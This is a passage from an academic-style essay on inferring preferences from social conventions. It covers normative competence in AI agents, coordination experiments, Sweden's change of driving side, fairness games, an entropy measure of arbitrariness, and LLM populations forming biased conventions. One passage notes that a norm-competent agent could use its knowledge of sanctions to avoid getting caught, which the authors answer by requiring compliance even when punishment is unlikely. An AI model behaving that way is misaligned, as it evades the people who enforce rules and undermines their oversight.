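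An observer who saw these agents avoid the harmless berry would be wrong to infer that they disliked it, since it was worth 4 points like the others. But it would also be wrong to dismiss the avoidance as noise, because it is evidence that the group enforces its taboos, including the one that protects its members from poison.

### Normative competence

In a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose to build AI systems around this kind of evidence. Most current methods instead train a model on people's stated preferences or on written principles. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield calls this the wrong way to think about alignment. She argues that a person who landed in any human community could work out its rules without bringing a list of them. She gives the example of an image generator that has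 learned not to draw only white men and then applies that rule to German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would know not to do this, or would ask what the pictures were for.

The missing ability is normative competence, the agenda's term for detecting sanctions, tracing them to the behavior that caused them, and adjusting. On this view, a norm results from many people punishing the same things. To do that, they need a shared way of deciding what counts as a violation. These "classification institutions" include conversations around a fire, councils of elders and courts.

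In the formal version, an agent enters a community without knowing which actions its members treat as violations, how they punish violations, or how they normally behave. The agent's reward combines ordinary payoffs with the sanctions it expects, and it updates its beliefs from what it observes. It is competent to within a margin ε if, across the range of communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the rules from the start. The margin can't always be zero, because when the only way to discover a rule is to break it, even the best newcomer will incur sanctions that an informed agent would avoid.

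The formal version of this approach can handle pure conventions, even though people often don't punish departures from them, because the agent also learns how others behave and what it gains by fitting in. In the driving example, it would learn the share p of drivers who keep right and how much it would lose from a mismatch. It would not need to estimate any driver's taste t. In London, it would therefore keep left without inferring anything about what Londoners like.

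Sanctions are hard to interpret because, as *Reading the Room* points out, they often don't indicate which rule someone broke. A visitor who gets a cold look after a greeting may have bowed too low, too late or to the wrong person. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an early attempt to help, in which an agent predicts whether the community will criticize an action and whether a given institution will, then gives more weight to institutions whose judgments match the community's. As more of the surrounding agents ignored an institution without authority, the agent learned to ignore it too. Current language models still find the general task difficult, and the best one in *NormGym* both completed its own task and obeyed a hidden norm only 55.3 percent of the time.

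A competent agent could also use its knowledge of sanctions to avoid getting caught. The agenda therefore requires normative compliance as well, which means following the community's rules even when punishment is unlikely. The measure of compliance is how many more punishable actions the agent takes, noticed or not, than it would if it behaved as the community's equilibrium prescribes.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. They fear that if machines replaced human trading partners and never punished anyone, people would have less reason to comply. The 2018 silly-rules paper raised a related question about self-driving cars. If many of them ignored drivers' arbitrary rules, people might learn less about whether others still enforce the important ones. Cars that enforced the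 arbitrary rules, however, might make a loose custom more rigid and less informative. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

### Whether following norms means copying bad ones

Communities enforce cruel rules as well as kind ones, so a system that follows norms whatever their content may follow the cruel ones too. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) raises the narrower worry that a robot learning norms from children's stories written 10 or 20 years ago might pick up ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned, and help preserve them. Normative competence is a good answer to that problem, because a competent system tracks what people punish now, but it doesn't help when a current norm is bad.

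Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell draw one reply from Adam Smith, who held that a moral person imagines how an impartial, well-informed spectator would judge her. She tries to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody would actually blame her. Similarly, they want AI agents to avoid acts that would be fairly punished and to take part in punishing others fairly. But an agent can't learn which punishments are fair just by watching what people punish. The agenda describes the spectator as judging by the community's own standards, so if those are bad, the spectator's verdicts will be too. If fairness means more than meeting those standards, the system also needs to know something about values.

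Another reply is that communities can use democracy to change their rules without falling apart, as they did when they began to require seat belts and to forbid businesses to turn customers away because of race. The agenda proposes new bodies called Model Specification Institutions, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would decide how AI agents should behave. The institutions would publish standards and examples, and answer agents' questions about unclear cases as they arose. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who took part.

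This leaves the correction of bad norms to people, which seems right. However, the underlying theory explains how any group keeps its rules stable, and a competent agent could fit into a dictatorship as easily as into a democracy. The agenda's response is that democracies depend on ordinary people refusing to go along with unlawful orders, such as a demand that employers fire the government's critics. A retailers' association could similarly commit its members' AI agents to ignore political pressure when they choose suppliers. That would help when officials defy good laws, but not when the law is unjust.

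The agenda also allows for dissent, since the abilities it lists for agents include telling a deliberate breach meant to contest a norm from a malfunction. But its measure of compliance doesn't separate dissent from other violations, so a principled refusal and a secret theft would each count as one punishable action. Agents that enforce norms could do particular harm where people follow a rule only because they wrongly believe others support it, since each new enforcer would seem to confirm that belief.

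Hadfield's talk suggests why she would resist a critic's proposal that machines consult people's own preferences instead. She holds that shared norms fundamentally shape what is in people's heads, so someone who grew up with a bad norm may sincerely prefer it. But the low support for genital cutting among women in Burkina Faso suggests that norms don't shape everyone completely.

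## Whether fixed preferences lie beneath conventions

Hadfield claims that shared norms shape what is in people's heads. A more radical version of this claim is that culture produces people's tastes along with their conventions. In the driving example, each driver had a taste t and a coordination benefit b, and the problem was to measure them. If the more radical version is right, there may be no fixed t for a learner to recover.

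### Behavior as pattern completion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people act much as a large language model writes, by continuing patterns learned from their culture. A person recognizes what kind of situation she is in and who she is in it, then does what she has learned someone like her would do there.

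Their example is Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. Her choice goes through these steps:

1. What she sees enters a "global workspace", a short-lived store of whatever is on her mind.
2. Her memory adds anything relevant, such as that she is hungry and likes apples.
3. A pattern-completion network, which Leibo and colleagues compare to a language model in her brain, predicts what Alice does next. The likeliest continuation is that she eats the apple.
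4. She does it, and the episode goes into her memory, where it can influence later choices.

If Alice also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save him the apple, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering a ban on eating apples would have a similar effect, but in many more situations. She never compares the value of an apple with the value of a banana.

According to the theory, people first hold a new rule in memory, where they can state it and argue about it. With enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network itself, and they follow it automatically, often without being able to say why. Argument then hardly affects it. This would explain why people today don't blow their noses on tablecloths even when they are alone.

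Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behavior that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, a driver is sensitive to convention if changing her memories of cars keeping right into memories of cars keeping left would make her more likely to keep left, and changing more of them would increase the effect. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. It can influence only bystanders, as when someone complains to a friend about a prime minister who will never hear of it. Behavior is normative when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it and that pattern is itself a convention among strangers. Because these definitions don't mention payoffs, they cover more than Lewis's does, including practices that benefit nobody.

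The memory test would separate two of the drivers who behaved alike in their home town, since the conformer would change sides and the enthusiast would not. But a conformer who had kept right for 40 years might not change sides either, because her habit no longer depended on particular memories. The convention would have turned her into something like an enthusiast.

### The argument from simplicity

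Leibo and colleagues accept that rational-choice theories, which treat people as maximizing some measure of value, can explain many of the same facts. They argue that their own theory is simpler because it assumes only pattern completion, while a rational-choice theorist has to assume that people maximize and also specify, from outside the theory, what they value in each context. They treat weighing consequences as a practice that some communities teach and enforce, as when a journal rejects an economist's paper for violating the axioms of expected utility.

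They support this with a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows but don't understand some of the design trade-offs. Most interviewees justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". A learner that inferred a reward function from their bows would attribute to them preferences about features they had never considered. Leibo and colleagues also cite research on same-sex marriage in the United States, where states legalized it at different times and legalization itself appears to have changed people's attitudes.

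One objection to inverse reinforcement learning is that it assumes a fixed reward function. Someone who prefers rock music one year and electronic music the next violates that assumption, although she has only changed her mind. This is a fair criticism of the standard methods, but a learner could let its estimates change over time.

The claim to simplicity is less convincing. A network trained on a whole culture contains far more assumptions than b and t do, even if the theorist doesn't have to write them down. The driving model is also easier to test than the pattern theory. Once a learner has estimated b and t, it has to predict what a driver will do in a town where most people keep left, and that prediction can be wrong. The pattern theory can accommodate almost any result because it treats maximizing as one learned script among many. Alice is also hungry before the process starts, and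 she did not learn hunger from her culture, even if she learned to like apples from it.

### Preferences as a target for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. It criticizes the "preferentist" view that people roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone it serves. The paper argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than simply having them. A single number for how much someone prefers an option leaves out those reasons. A guest might send a thank-you note out of gratitude or for fear of gossip, and the number could be the same in both cases.

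Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant. They say everyone affected should negotiate these standards. An assistant could then remind a guest about the thank-you note because it is customary, without deciding whether she likes writing such notes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues make a similar argument in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of the pattern theory. They argue that societies work without shared goals because they have ways of resolving conflicts.

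If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, people's reasons lie beneath a convention for a learner to find. But on the pattern theory, those reasons may also be something people learned to say.

Replacing preferences with negotiated standards also mostly postpones the problem, because people bring their preferences to the negotiation. If most women in a community privately opposed genital cutting but each believed that the others supported it, they could agree on a standard that few of them wanted.

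### Wants that a convention did not create

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that people resist, resent and sometimes abandon conventions. If the women in Burkina Faso who lived with genital cutting had got their preferences from that convention, we would expect far more of them to have approved of it.

Leibo and colleagues reply that people are not cultural puppets, since each person belongs to several groups and has several identities. On this view, a woman who opposes cutting may be following another learned pattern, such as how a nurse, a mother or a member of a reform movement would act. Reformers do often appeal to identity. But this reply could explain any act of resistance after the fact, and it gives pain a strangely minor role, since someone can object to an injury without having learned from another culture that injuries are bad.

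A learner needs only some of people's wants to be independent of the convention it is studying. Those wants can still change over a lifetime and be shaped by culture. Drivers want to avoid collisions whichever side they use, which explains why they keep right in one country and left in another. Participants in Tan and Ong's tray study thought a norm would make people more likely to want to return a tray. They could be right even if not all wants come from norms. Experiments are needed to measure how much a convention adds to the wants people already had.

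### Nine rounds of red and blue

Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, tested whether a convention gains force simply because people have followed it together. As Guala describes the design in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, groups of three students sat at separate computers and could not communicate. In each round, every student chose red or blue, and all three earned 10 tokens if their choices matched. Red had an early advantage, perhaps because its button was on the left, where people tend to look first. In a sample of 141 participants, 93 chose red in the first round, and 94 were choosing it after eight rounds.

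In the tenth and last round, one member of each group privately learned that the payoffs had changed. All three would get 200 tokens if she followed the group's convention, but she would get 300 and the others nothing if she broke it. She knew the others were unaware of the change but would find out afterwards. A token was worth three euro cents, so following the convention cost her three euros.

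Only 29 percent broke it. The rest might have kept to it just because they cared about the other players' earnings, so Guala and Mittone gave other participants the same choice without the nine earlier rounds. Two players chose a color, and the third saw their choices and decided whether to match them. In this version, 68 percent took the 300 tokens.

Guala concludes that following a convention together creates a pressure to conform, beyond self-interest and ordinary concern for others. He considers habit an unlikely explanation, because small changes in payoffs easily upset conventions in other experiments. In a later study with four rounds in which deviating was tempting, people did not learn to deviate with practice. Reciprocity also does not seem to be the main cause. The results were about the same when a computer made the other two players' choices in the last round, which left no kindness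 to repay.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the convention, because the nine rounds also gave the players a shared history of making money together. They might have been just as loyal to partners with whom they had succeeded at some other task. Guala cites an experiment in which a much briefer history made a large difference. When people chose between taking 800 tokens and splitting them equally with someone, 78 percent took everything. That fell to 44 percent when the other person had first chosen not to opt out of the game.

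Przepiorka, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2022), in *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, provide more direct evidence. They asked participants what people ought to do and what others believed, and recorded whether participants approved of one another's behavior. Conventions gained normative force even within a short experiment, and resisted change when the incentives changed. The resistance was stronger when the convention led to equal outcomes and when the change in incentives was small.

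A learner that estimated people's concern for others from the version of the red and blue game without a history would expect 32 percent to conform in the tenth round, when 71 percent did. If it used the tenth round instead, it would expect strangers to be much more generous than they are. It would also be wrong to infer that someone who gave up three euros to choose red must like red. She chose it because it was the color her group had settled on. The convention had given her a new motive, but that motive still depended on the group.

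### Sweden's change of sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, while its neighbors on the mainland drove on the right. In October 1955 the government held an advisory referendum on changing sides. According to the government bill that later proposed the change (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963), about 53 percent of those eligible voted. Of the votes cast, 82.9 percent were for staying on the left, 15.5 percent for moving to the right, and the rest were blank.

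This looks like strong evidence of a taste for the left, but the ballot asked about changing sides and not about which side was better. Suppose that t is a voter's taste for the right, as before, that g is what she would gain from driving on the same side as neighboring countries, and that c is what the change would cost her. The coordination benefit b drops out, because everyone would change together and she would match the other drivers either way. She should vote for the change only if

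t + g > c.

A voter with no preference for either side would therefore vote to stay on the left if c was greater than g. There were good reasons to think c was greater. An official committee reported in 1954 that neither side was technically better, and it listed two serious arguments against changing, the expense and a probable short-term rise in accidents. The referendum bill assumed a cost of about 200 million kronor, according to a motion in the lower house of parliament, the Andra kammaren (1955). The committee expected more accidents for the generation then living and fewer for later ones, so a voter who thought only of her own safety had a reason to vote against the change. The committee still recommended it, mainly because of growing international traffic.

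Parliament approved the change in 1963 by almost six to one without another referendum. Ivan Svanström, a member of the upper house, objected to overriding so clear a referendum result, but he also thought a new vote might well go differently (Svanström 1963, *Motioner i Första kammaren, nr 602 år 1963*). If he was right, opinion had shifted before anyone had switched sides of the road, which fits a rise in g better than a change of habit. But this was one politician's guess, and it supported his call for a second referendum.

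Sweden switched to right-hand driving on September 3, 1967. In *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, Baldwin reports a poll taken nearly two months later in which 57 percent favored the change and 20 percent opposed it. The cost had risen to over 600 million kronor, but the feared accidents had not happened. Fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season, perhaps partly because of lower speed limits and nearly 150,000 volunteers at busy crosswalks.

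The same equation can explain both results. Sweden had already switched by the time of the poll, and switching back would have cost roughly c again. A person would therefore want to stay on the right as long as t + g was greater than −c. Anyone whose t + g lay between −c and c would have opposed a change in either direction, including people with no taste for either side and people with a mild taste for the left. The poll figures are evidence only against a strong and widespread taste for the left.

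They don't show that people's tastes were fixed, either. Perhaps Swedes came to like driving on the right because they now did it, as the pattern theory would predict. Baldwin suggests that some may have accepted the inevitable. The poll was also taken twelve years after the 1955 referendum and asked a different question, and nearly half the electorate had not voted in the referendum.

Habits clearly affected behavior, but they did not change along with opinions. A survey after the change found that the average driver had lapsed into driving on the left at least once. About twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. Most people supported driving on the right at the time. A learner that treated these lapses as choices would have inferred that people who were trying to keep right still preferred the left.

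Even a secret ballot, then, can mislead a learner about a convention. The referendum measured whether people wanted to switch sides of the road, given the expense and disruption of switching. An AI system advising the government in 1955 could have correctly reported that most voters opposed the change, but it would have been mistaken to infer that they would be worse off driving on the right once the change was over.

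### Fairness in laboratory games

Economists have had a similar dispute about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second person accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), explain this by a stable dislike of inequality. In their model, a person who gets x while the other gets y values the outcome at x − α(y − x) if she is behind and x − β(x − y) if she is ahead. Here α measures how much she minds having less, and β how much she minds having more. When the sum is $10, she accepts an offer of s dollars if s − α(10 − 2s) is at least zero, so s must be at least 10α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt assumed the following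 mix of people.

| α | Share of people | Smallest offer they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 |

They also assumed that β was 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the remaining 40 percent. Each extra dollar a proposer offers costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so anyone with β above 0.5 offers half. The others offer less but have to allow for the risk of rejection, so their best offers are $3.33 when β is 0 and $4.44 when it is 0.25. The model therefore predicts that 70 percent of offers will be between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, which is close to the share in the experiments Fehr and Schmidt pooled.

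The close match isn't an independent test, because they chose the numbers with ultimatum games in mind. Their better evidence comes from applying the same preferences to other games. When several proposers compete for one responder, for instance, they end up offering her nearly everything. The model predicts this even for people who dislike inequality, since no single proposer can prevent an unequal result.

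In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected that the ultimatum data constrain the theory's parameters too little, that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen values that helped the theory fit other data, and that plain self-interest also predicts the result of the competitive game. Fehr and Schmidt rejected these charges in a published reply. In *Social Norms or Social Preferences?* (2010), Binmore argues that people bring into the laboratory norms that evolved for the repeated dealings of everyday life, where someone who accepts a bad deal today can expect another tomorrow. On this view, a person who rejects $2 from a stranger is following a convention in a setting where it brings no benefit.

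Differences between societies favor Binmore's view. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies, in which average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent. The Orma of Kenya recognized a game about contributing to a common fund as *harambee*, their practice of collecting money for projects such as schools. A defender of fixed preferences could assign each society its own mix of α and β, but that is like explaining which side of the road a country drives on by its drivers' love of that side.

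Stable preferences should also carry over from one game to another in the same person. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann tested this in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2011) by having the same people play four games. Inequality aversion predicted the group's behavior fairly well, but individuals' behavior less well. A learner could therefore fit a population accurately and still be wrong about the person it was supposed to help.

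### Waiting at a red light

In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov measured how much people care about rules for their own sake. Each participant guided a figure past five traffic lights on a computer screen. The instructions said that the rule was to wait at each light until it turned green, which took five seconds. There was no traffic and no penalty for crossing on red, but participants lost about eight cents per second. Obeying the rule at all five lights cost about two dollars, and no other participant gained from it.

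Participants then played games about sharing and cooperation. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped those who had waited longer together, and likewise those who had waited less. In a repeated game with a common fund, the groups of rule-followers, who had waited longer, kept up their contributions much better. Rule-followers also tended to give more when they could divide money as they liked. A dislike of inequality alone would not easily explain why waiting at an imaginary traffic light predicts generosity.

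Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the results with a model in which people value money but also dislike departing from norms, some more than others. They also asked participants what the norms in the games were. The model has the same general form as the norm-augmented reward in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, someone with a β of 0.6 should share equally whatever the local norm, whereas in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's, someone who cares about norms should give half where the norm is half and a quarter where the norm is a quarter.

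The task is limited evidence because participants may have waited to please the experimenters, who had just told them the rule. The same wish to please could also have made them more generous in front of those experimenters. The task also does not rule out fixed preferences, since a person's concern for rules might itself be a stable trait. If so, a learner could keep its estimate of how much a person cares about norms when she moves to another society, but it would have to learn that society's norms.

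## Whether behavior can show that a practice is arbitrary

A learner that follows someone to a new society has to guess which practices will differ there. The best candidates are those that could easily have turned out differently in the old society, such as which side of the road people drive on. To find them, the learner needs some idea of what "could have turned out differently" means, and some evidence besides the practice itself.

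### Degrees of arbitrariness

Under Lewis's definition, a regularity either is a convention or isn't. O'Connor (2020), in *Measuring Conventionality*, treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree. She asks how hard it would be to predict which practice a society will settle on. Her measure is Shannon entropy, the average amount someone learns by seeing the result of an uncertain process. If outcome i has probability Pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

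H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ.

Suppose a society is equally likely to end up keeping left or right. Each outcome then carries 1 bit of information, and the entropy is H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If 95 percent of societies would end up on the right, we learn little (0.074 bits) from seeing one on the right. We learn much more (4.32 bits) from seeing one on the left, but that is rare, so the entropy is only 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. Entropy is 0 when only one outcome is possible. It has no upper limit, because the number of possible outcomes can be very large. For example, a great many words could have meant "fork".

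On this measure, a practice is wholly unconventional only if its entropy is exactly 0, and O'Connor expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. Most practices are also partly functional. She calculates entropy from a 1973 survey of how 185 societies divide work between men and women. Hunting large water animals, which only men do, scores 0. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and making leather goods, which is men's work in about half of societies and women's in the rest, scores 0.99. The order of subject, verb and object in a sentence has an entropy of 1.57 bits across 402 languages, compared with 2.59 if all six orders were equally common. Some linguists think the common orders spread information more evenly through a sentence, which may be a reason to use them, but not one strong enough to make all languages settle on the same order.

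The measure needs probabilities, and estimating them by counting societies can mislead. Societies copy their neighbors, so a count can make one outcome look more natural than it is. Societies also face different conditions, which can make a practice look arbitrary when it isn't. Suppose half of all villages get heavy snow and build steep roofs, while the other half are dry and build flat ones. The entropy of roof shapes is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss, although no village chose its roof arbitrarily. If we count snowy and dry villages separately, the entropy is 0 in each group. O'Connor accepts that the result depends on how a researcher describes the situation, and recommends choosing a description that suits the question. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but a learner could follow it only if it already knew that snow matters to roof shape.

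High entropy also doesn't mean that people don't care. In many societies, either sex could have ended up doing leatherwork, but a woman who wants to do it in a society that reserves it for men is not indifferent to the convention.

### Comparing groups

Traffic in a second town with the opposite convention can separate a driver's coordination benefit b from her taste for the right, t, provided that b and t are the same in both places. The two places need not be mirror images. Suppose that only 5 percent of drivers keep right in a second country. There 2p − 1 is −0.90 and the log-odds of keeping right are −2.94, so the learner now has two equations:

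0.96b + t = 3.89

−0.90b + t = −2.94

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.86b = 6.84. So b is 3.68 and t is 0.36, which means drivers in both countries care mostly about matching others and slightly prefer driving on the right.

These values also give an estimate of how arbitrary the side of the road is. With b = 3.68 and t = 0.36, a country moves toward the right if more than about 39 percent of its drivers start there, and toward the left if fewer do. If every starting share were equally likely, 61 percent of countries would end up on the right. The entropy would be 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss, so the taste for the right makes the outcome only slightly more predictable.

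If tastes may differ between the countries, the learner has two equations and three unknowns, so the data don't determine a unique solution. Each row of this table fits the data from both countries perfectly.

| b | Taste for the right in the first country | Taste for the right in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | −2.94 |
| 3.68 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 6 | −1.87 | 2.46 |

In the top row, drivers in each country strongly prefer the side they use, and in the bottom row they would rather use the other side. The mild preference in the middle row depends entirely on the difference between 2 percent of drivers breaking the convention in one country and 5 percent in the other. The traffic would look exactly the same if nobody preferred either side but b were 4.05 in the first country and 3.27 in the second, perhaps because the second country's roads were emptier.

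A comparison is more informative when researchers can measure the conditions that might justify a difference. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, did this for cropsharing leases in Illinois, which give the landowner a fixed share of the harvest instead of rent. They analyzed 935 leases from a 1995 survey that also rated the quality of each farm's soil. In the north of the state, 94.8 percent of leases gave the tenant half the harvest. In the south, 53.5 percent gave the tenant two-thirds, 31 percent gave three-fifths and 14 percent gave half.

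The difference between the regions is partly functional, because southern soil is poorer on average and a tenant there needs a larger share to earn as much. But soil also varies within each region, and the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. If landowners and tenants set shares only by soil quality, shares should vary from farm to farm. Instead, nearly all the farms in one northern county split the crop equally, whatever their soil. Most southern tenants also got a larger share than northern tenants on equally good land.

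Young and Burke checked several other explanations. Wages were lower in the south, which should have made tenants' shares smaller there. The split of seed and fertilizer costs did not offset the differences, and better land did not seem to attract more productive tenants. The custom therefore affected income. Their companion paper from the same year, *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, found that tenants' net returns rose sharply with soil quality, because a fixed share let them keep some of the gain that would ordinarily go to the owner.

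Young and Burke explain the pattern with a model in which landowners care about both their income and using the same terms as their neighbors. They simulated 200 farms, with better soil on average in the north. When landowners gave no weight to conformity, tenants' shares closely followed soil quality. With a moderate weight, most northern tenants got 50 percent and most southern tenants got 60 percent. A larger weight made each region more uniform but did not merge the two customs. This is because a single custom would have to give tenants 60 percent everywhere to keep those on the poorest land, and northern owners would lose too much income.

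This is good evidence that crop shares are partly conventional, but that conclusion depends on the soil ratings and on having measured everything else that matters. A simple share might be a good way to motivate tenants whose work is hard to supervise. The survey also recorded each farm's location only by county, so Young and Burke could not estimate how strongly neighbors influenced one another. A northern landowner may offer half because her neighbors do or because she thinks an equal split is fair, and the lease would look the same in either case.

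In relativity, time and space enter calculations with opposite signs. Some physicists make time positive and space negative, and others do the reverse. The two conventions are equivalent because they give the same predictions. Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, identified the convention used in 22,500 papers. He measured each physicist's own preference from single-author papers, where no co-author could have influenced the choice.

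Most physicists stuck to one sign convention in the papers they wrote alone, even when they changed topics. Choices varied by field, with the version that makes time negative making up 14 percent of authors' choices in the branch of particle physics closest to experiment and 54 percent in gravitation and cosmology. Co-authors also tended to share a preference. About 66 percent of pairs agreed, weighted by how closely they had worked together, compared with 55 percent expected by chance.

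That agreement could come from influence between co-authors or from the habits of their field. Gautheron separated the two with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which both collaborators and research area influence each author. Both had an effect, but research area mattered more. It alone predicted 67.7 percent of authors' preferences, and adding co-authors and citations raised this only to 70.2 percent. He warns that hidden structure could distort these estimates. For example, if specialists in one narrow topic favored the same sign and mostly wrote with one another, the model would count the habits of their topic as personal influence.

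The study also shows that an arbitrary choice can matter to the people who make it. Neither sign convention is better in general, but a physicist who has used one for years would have to relearn which quantities are negative if she switched. An assistant would be wrong to change the signs in her draft because the two conventions are equivalent. It would also be wrong to treat her joint papers as evidence of what she likes, because when co-authors with different preferences wrote together, the paper most often followed the preference of the last author, who is usually the senior one.

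### Observing individuals apart from the group

Gautheron's use of single-author papers suggests another test: observing what people do when they have nobody to coordinate with. If they drop the practice, it probably depended on the group.

This test should work in the simulation that Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) describe in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, because they chose the agents' tastes themselves. The 24 agents ate berries of five colors, and each got 2 points for its favorite color and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them were the same color, so everyone could gain if the group replanted the whole field in one color. The agents learned to do this, and some planted a color they did not favor. With six agents favoring each of four colors, a field of red berries would go against the tastes of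 18 agents. An observer who had seen each agent choose berries alone would know that, but would learn less about the six who liked red, since they would plant red whether or not they cared what the others did.

Researchers can run a version of the test on language models that is impossible with people, because they can clear a model's memory of all previous encounters. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two copies picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. Each copy could see its last five encounters, but its instructions did not mention a larger group. The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per copy.

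All the letters were equally useful, but populations settled on some much more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in the copies' first choices, when their memories were empty. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 already favored some letters. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable bias, but their populations still came to favor particular letters. In a simpler game with only two letters, none of the models showed an initial bias, but all their populations developed one.

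The bias came from how the copies responded to experience. In one two-letter game, the choices were still balanced in the second encounter. By the third, after one sequence of two failures, the copies chose M 84.8 percent of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Each copy therefore had a bias, but testing the copies alone could not have revealed it because it appeared only once a copy had a history with others.

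A statistical test that finds no bias might have missed a small one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, reduced this risk by reading the probability of each word directly from the models. GPT-4o was neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but populations of it favored "African", and larger ones favored it more strongly. The share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 62.6 percent in the smallest groups shown to nearly 100 percent in the largest. O'Connor's measure, the entropy of the outcome, fell from 0.95 bits to about 0, although the individual models were the same. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more favored "gay".

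Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains the effect of group size by analogy with evolution. In a small population, chance can spread a trait that has no advantage, whereas in a large one, a trait with even a slight advantage usually prevails. When Tanaka had copies of GPT-4o choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the results for groups of eight varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat".

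The driving model behaves similarly. Suppose drivers with b = 3.68 and t = 0.36 all choose a side before they know what anyone else will do. Only their taste affects this choice, so about 59 percent start on the right. That is above the 39 percent threshold, so a large country ends up on the right every time. A taste of 0.01 would have the same effect in a large enough country. In a village, a few chance decisions could send everyone to the left. Therefore, if people begin by following their tastes, a large country's convention can show which side they liked, but not how much they liked it. If a law or a neighboring country decided where they began, the convention shows neither.

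Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models in the naming game might recognize it from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models, when asked, responded as if they were playing with a single partner. The best strategy in that game is to keep the first name that works, which would prevent a whole population from agreeing. They add that a committed minority could overturn an established name, which would not be expected if the models were following a memorized script. The reply is fairly convincing about how the groups reached agreement, but it doesn't settle whether training data caused the uneven reactions to mirror-image histories. The test on isolated models missed those reactions, whatever their cause.

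The test has another weakness when applied to people, because even someone who is alone has a lifetime of social experience. A physicist who writes a paper by herself learned her sign convention from teachers, textbooks or earlier co-authors. Private behavior can show that people keep up a practice without an audience, but not that they would have adopted it without one.

### Measuring expectations directly

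Researchers can also ask people what they think others expect, but participants have little reason to answer carefully and may give their own opinion or whatever makes them look good. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, address this by paying participants to match one another's answers. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in the session. They therefore do best by reporting what they think others will say, and a shared norm is the natural thing to agree on.

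Krupka and Weber applied the method to two versions of a game in which one person divides $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the person starts with all the money and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the person can give or take. The possible final divisions are the same, but the 199 raters, each of whom saw only one version, judged taking more harshly than failing to give. Ratings in this table run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

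| Final division | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Other participants then played the game for real money. Krupka and Weber assume that a player values an action at

V(money) + γN,

where V is the value of the money she keeps, N is the action's rating and γ is the weight she gives to norms. Because the two versions offer the same money but have different ratings, a difference in behavior between them can reveal γ.

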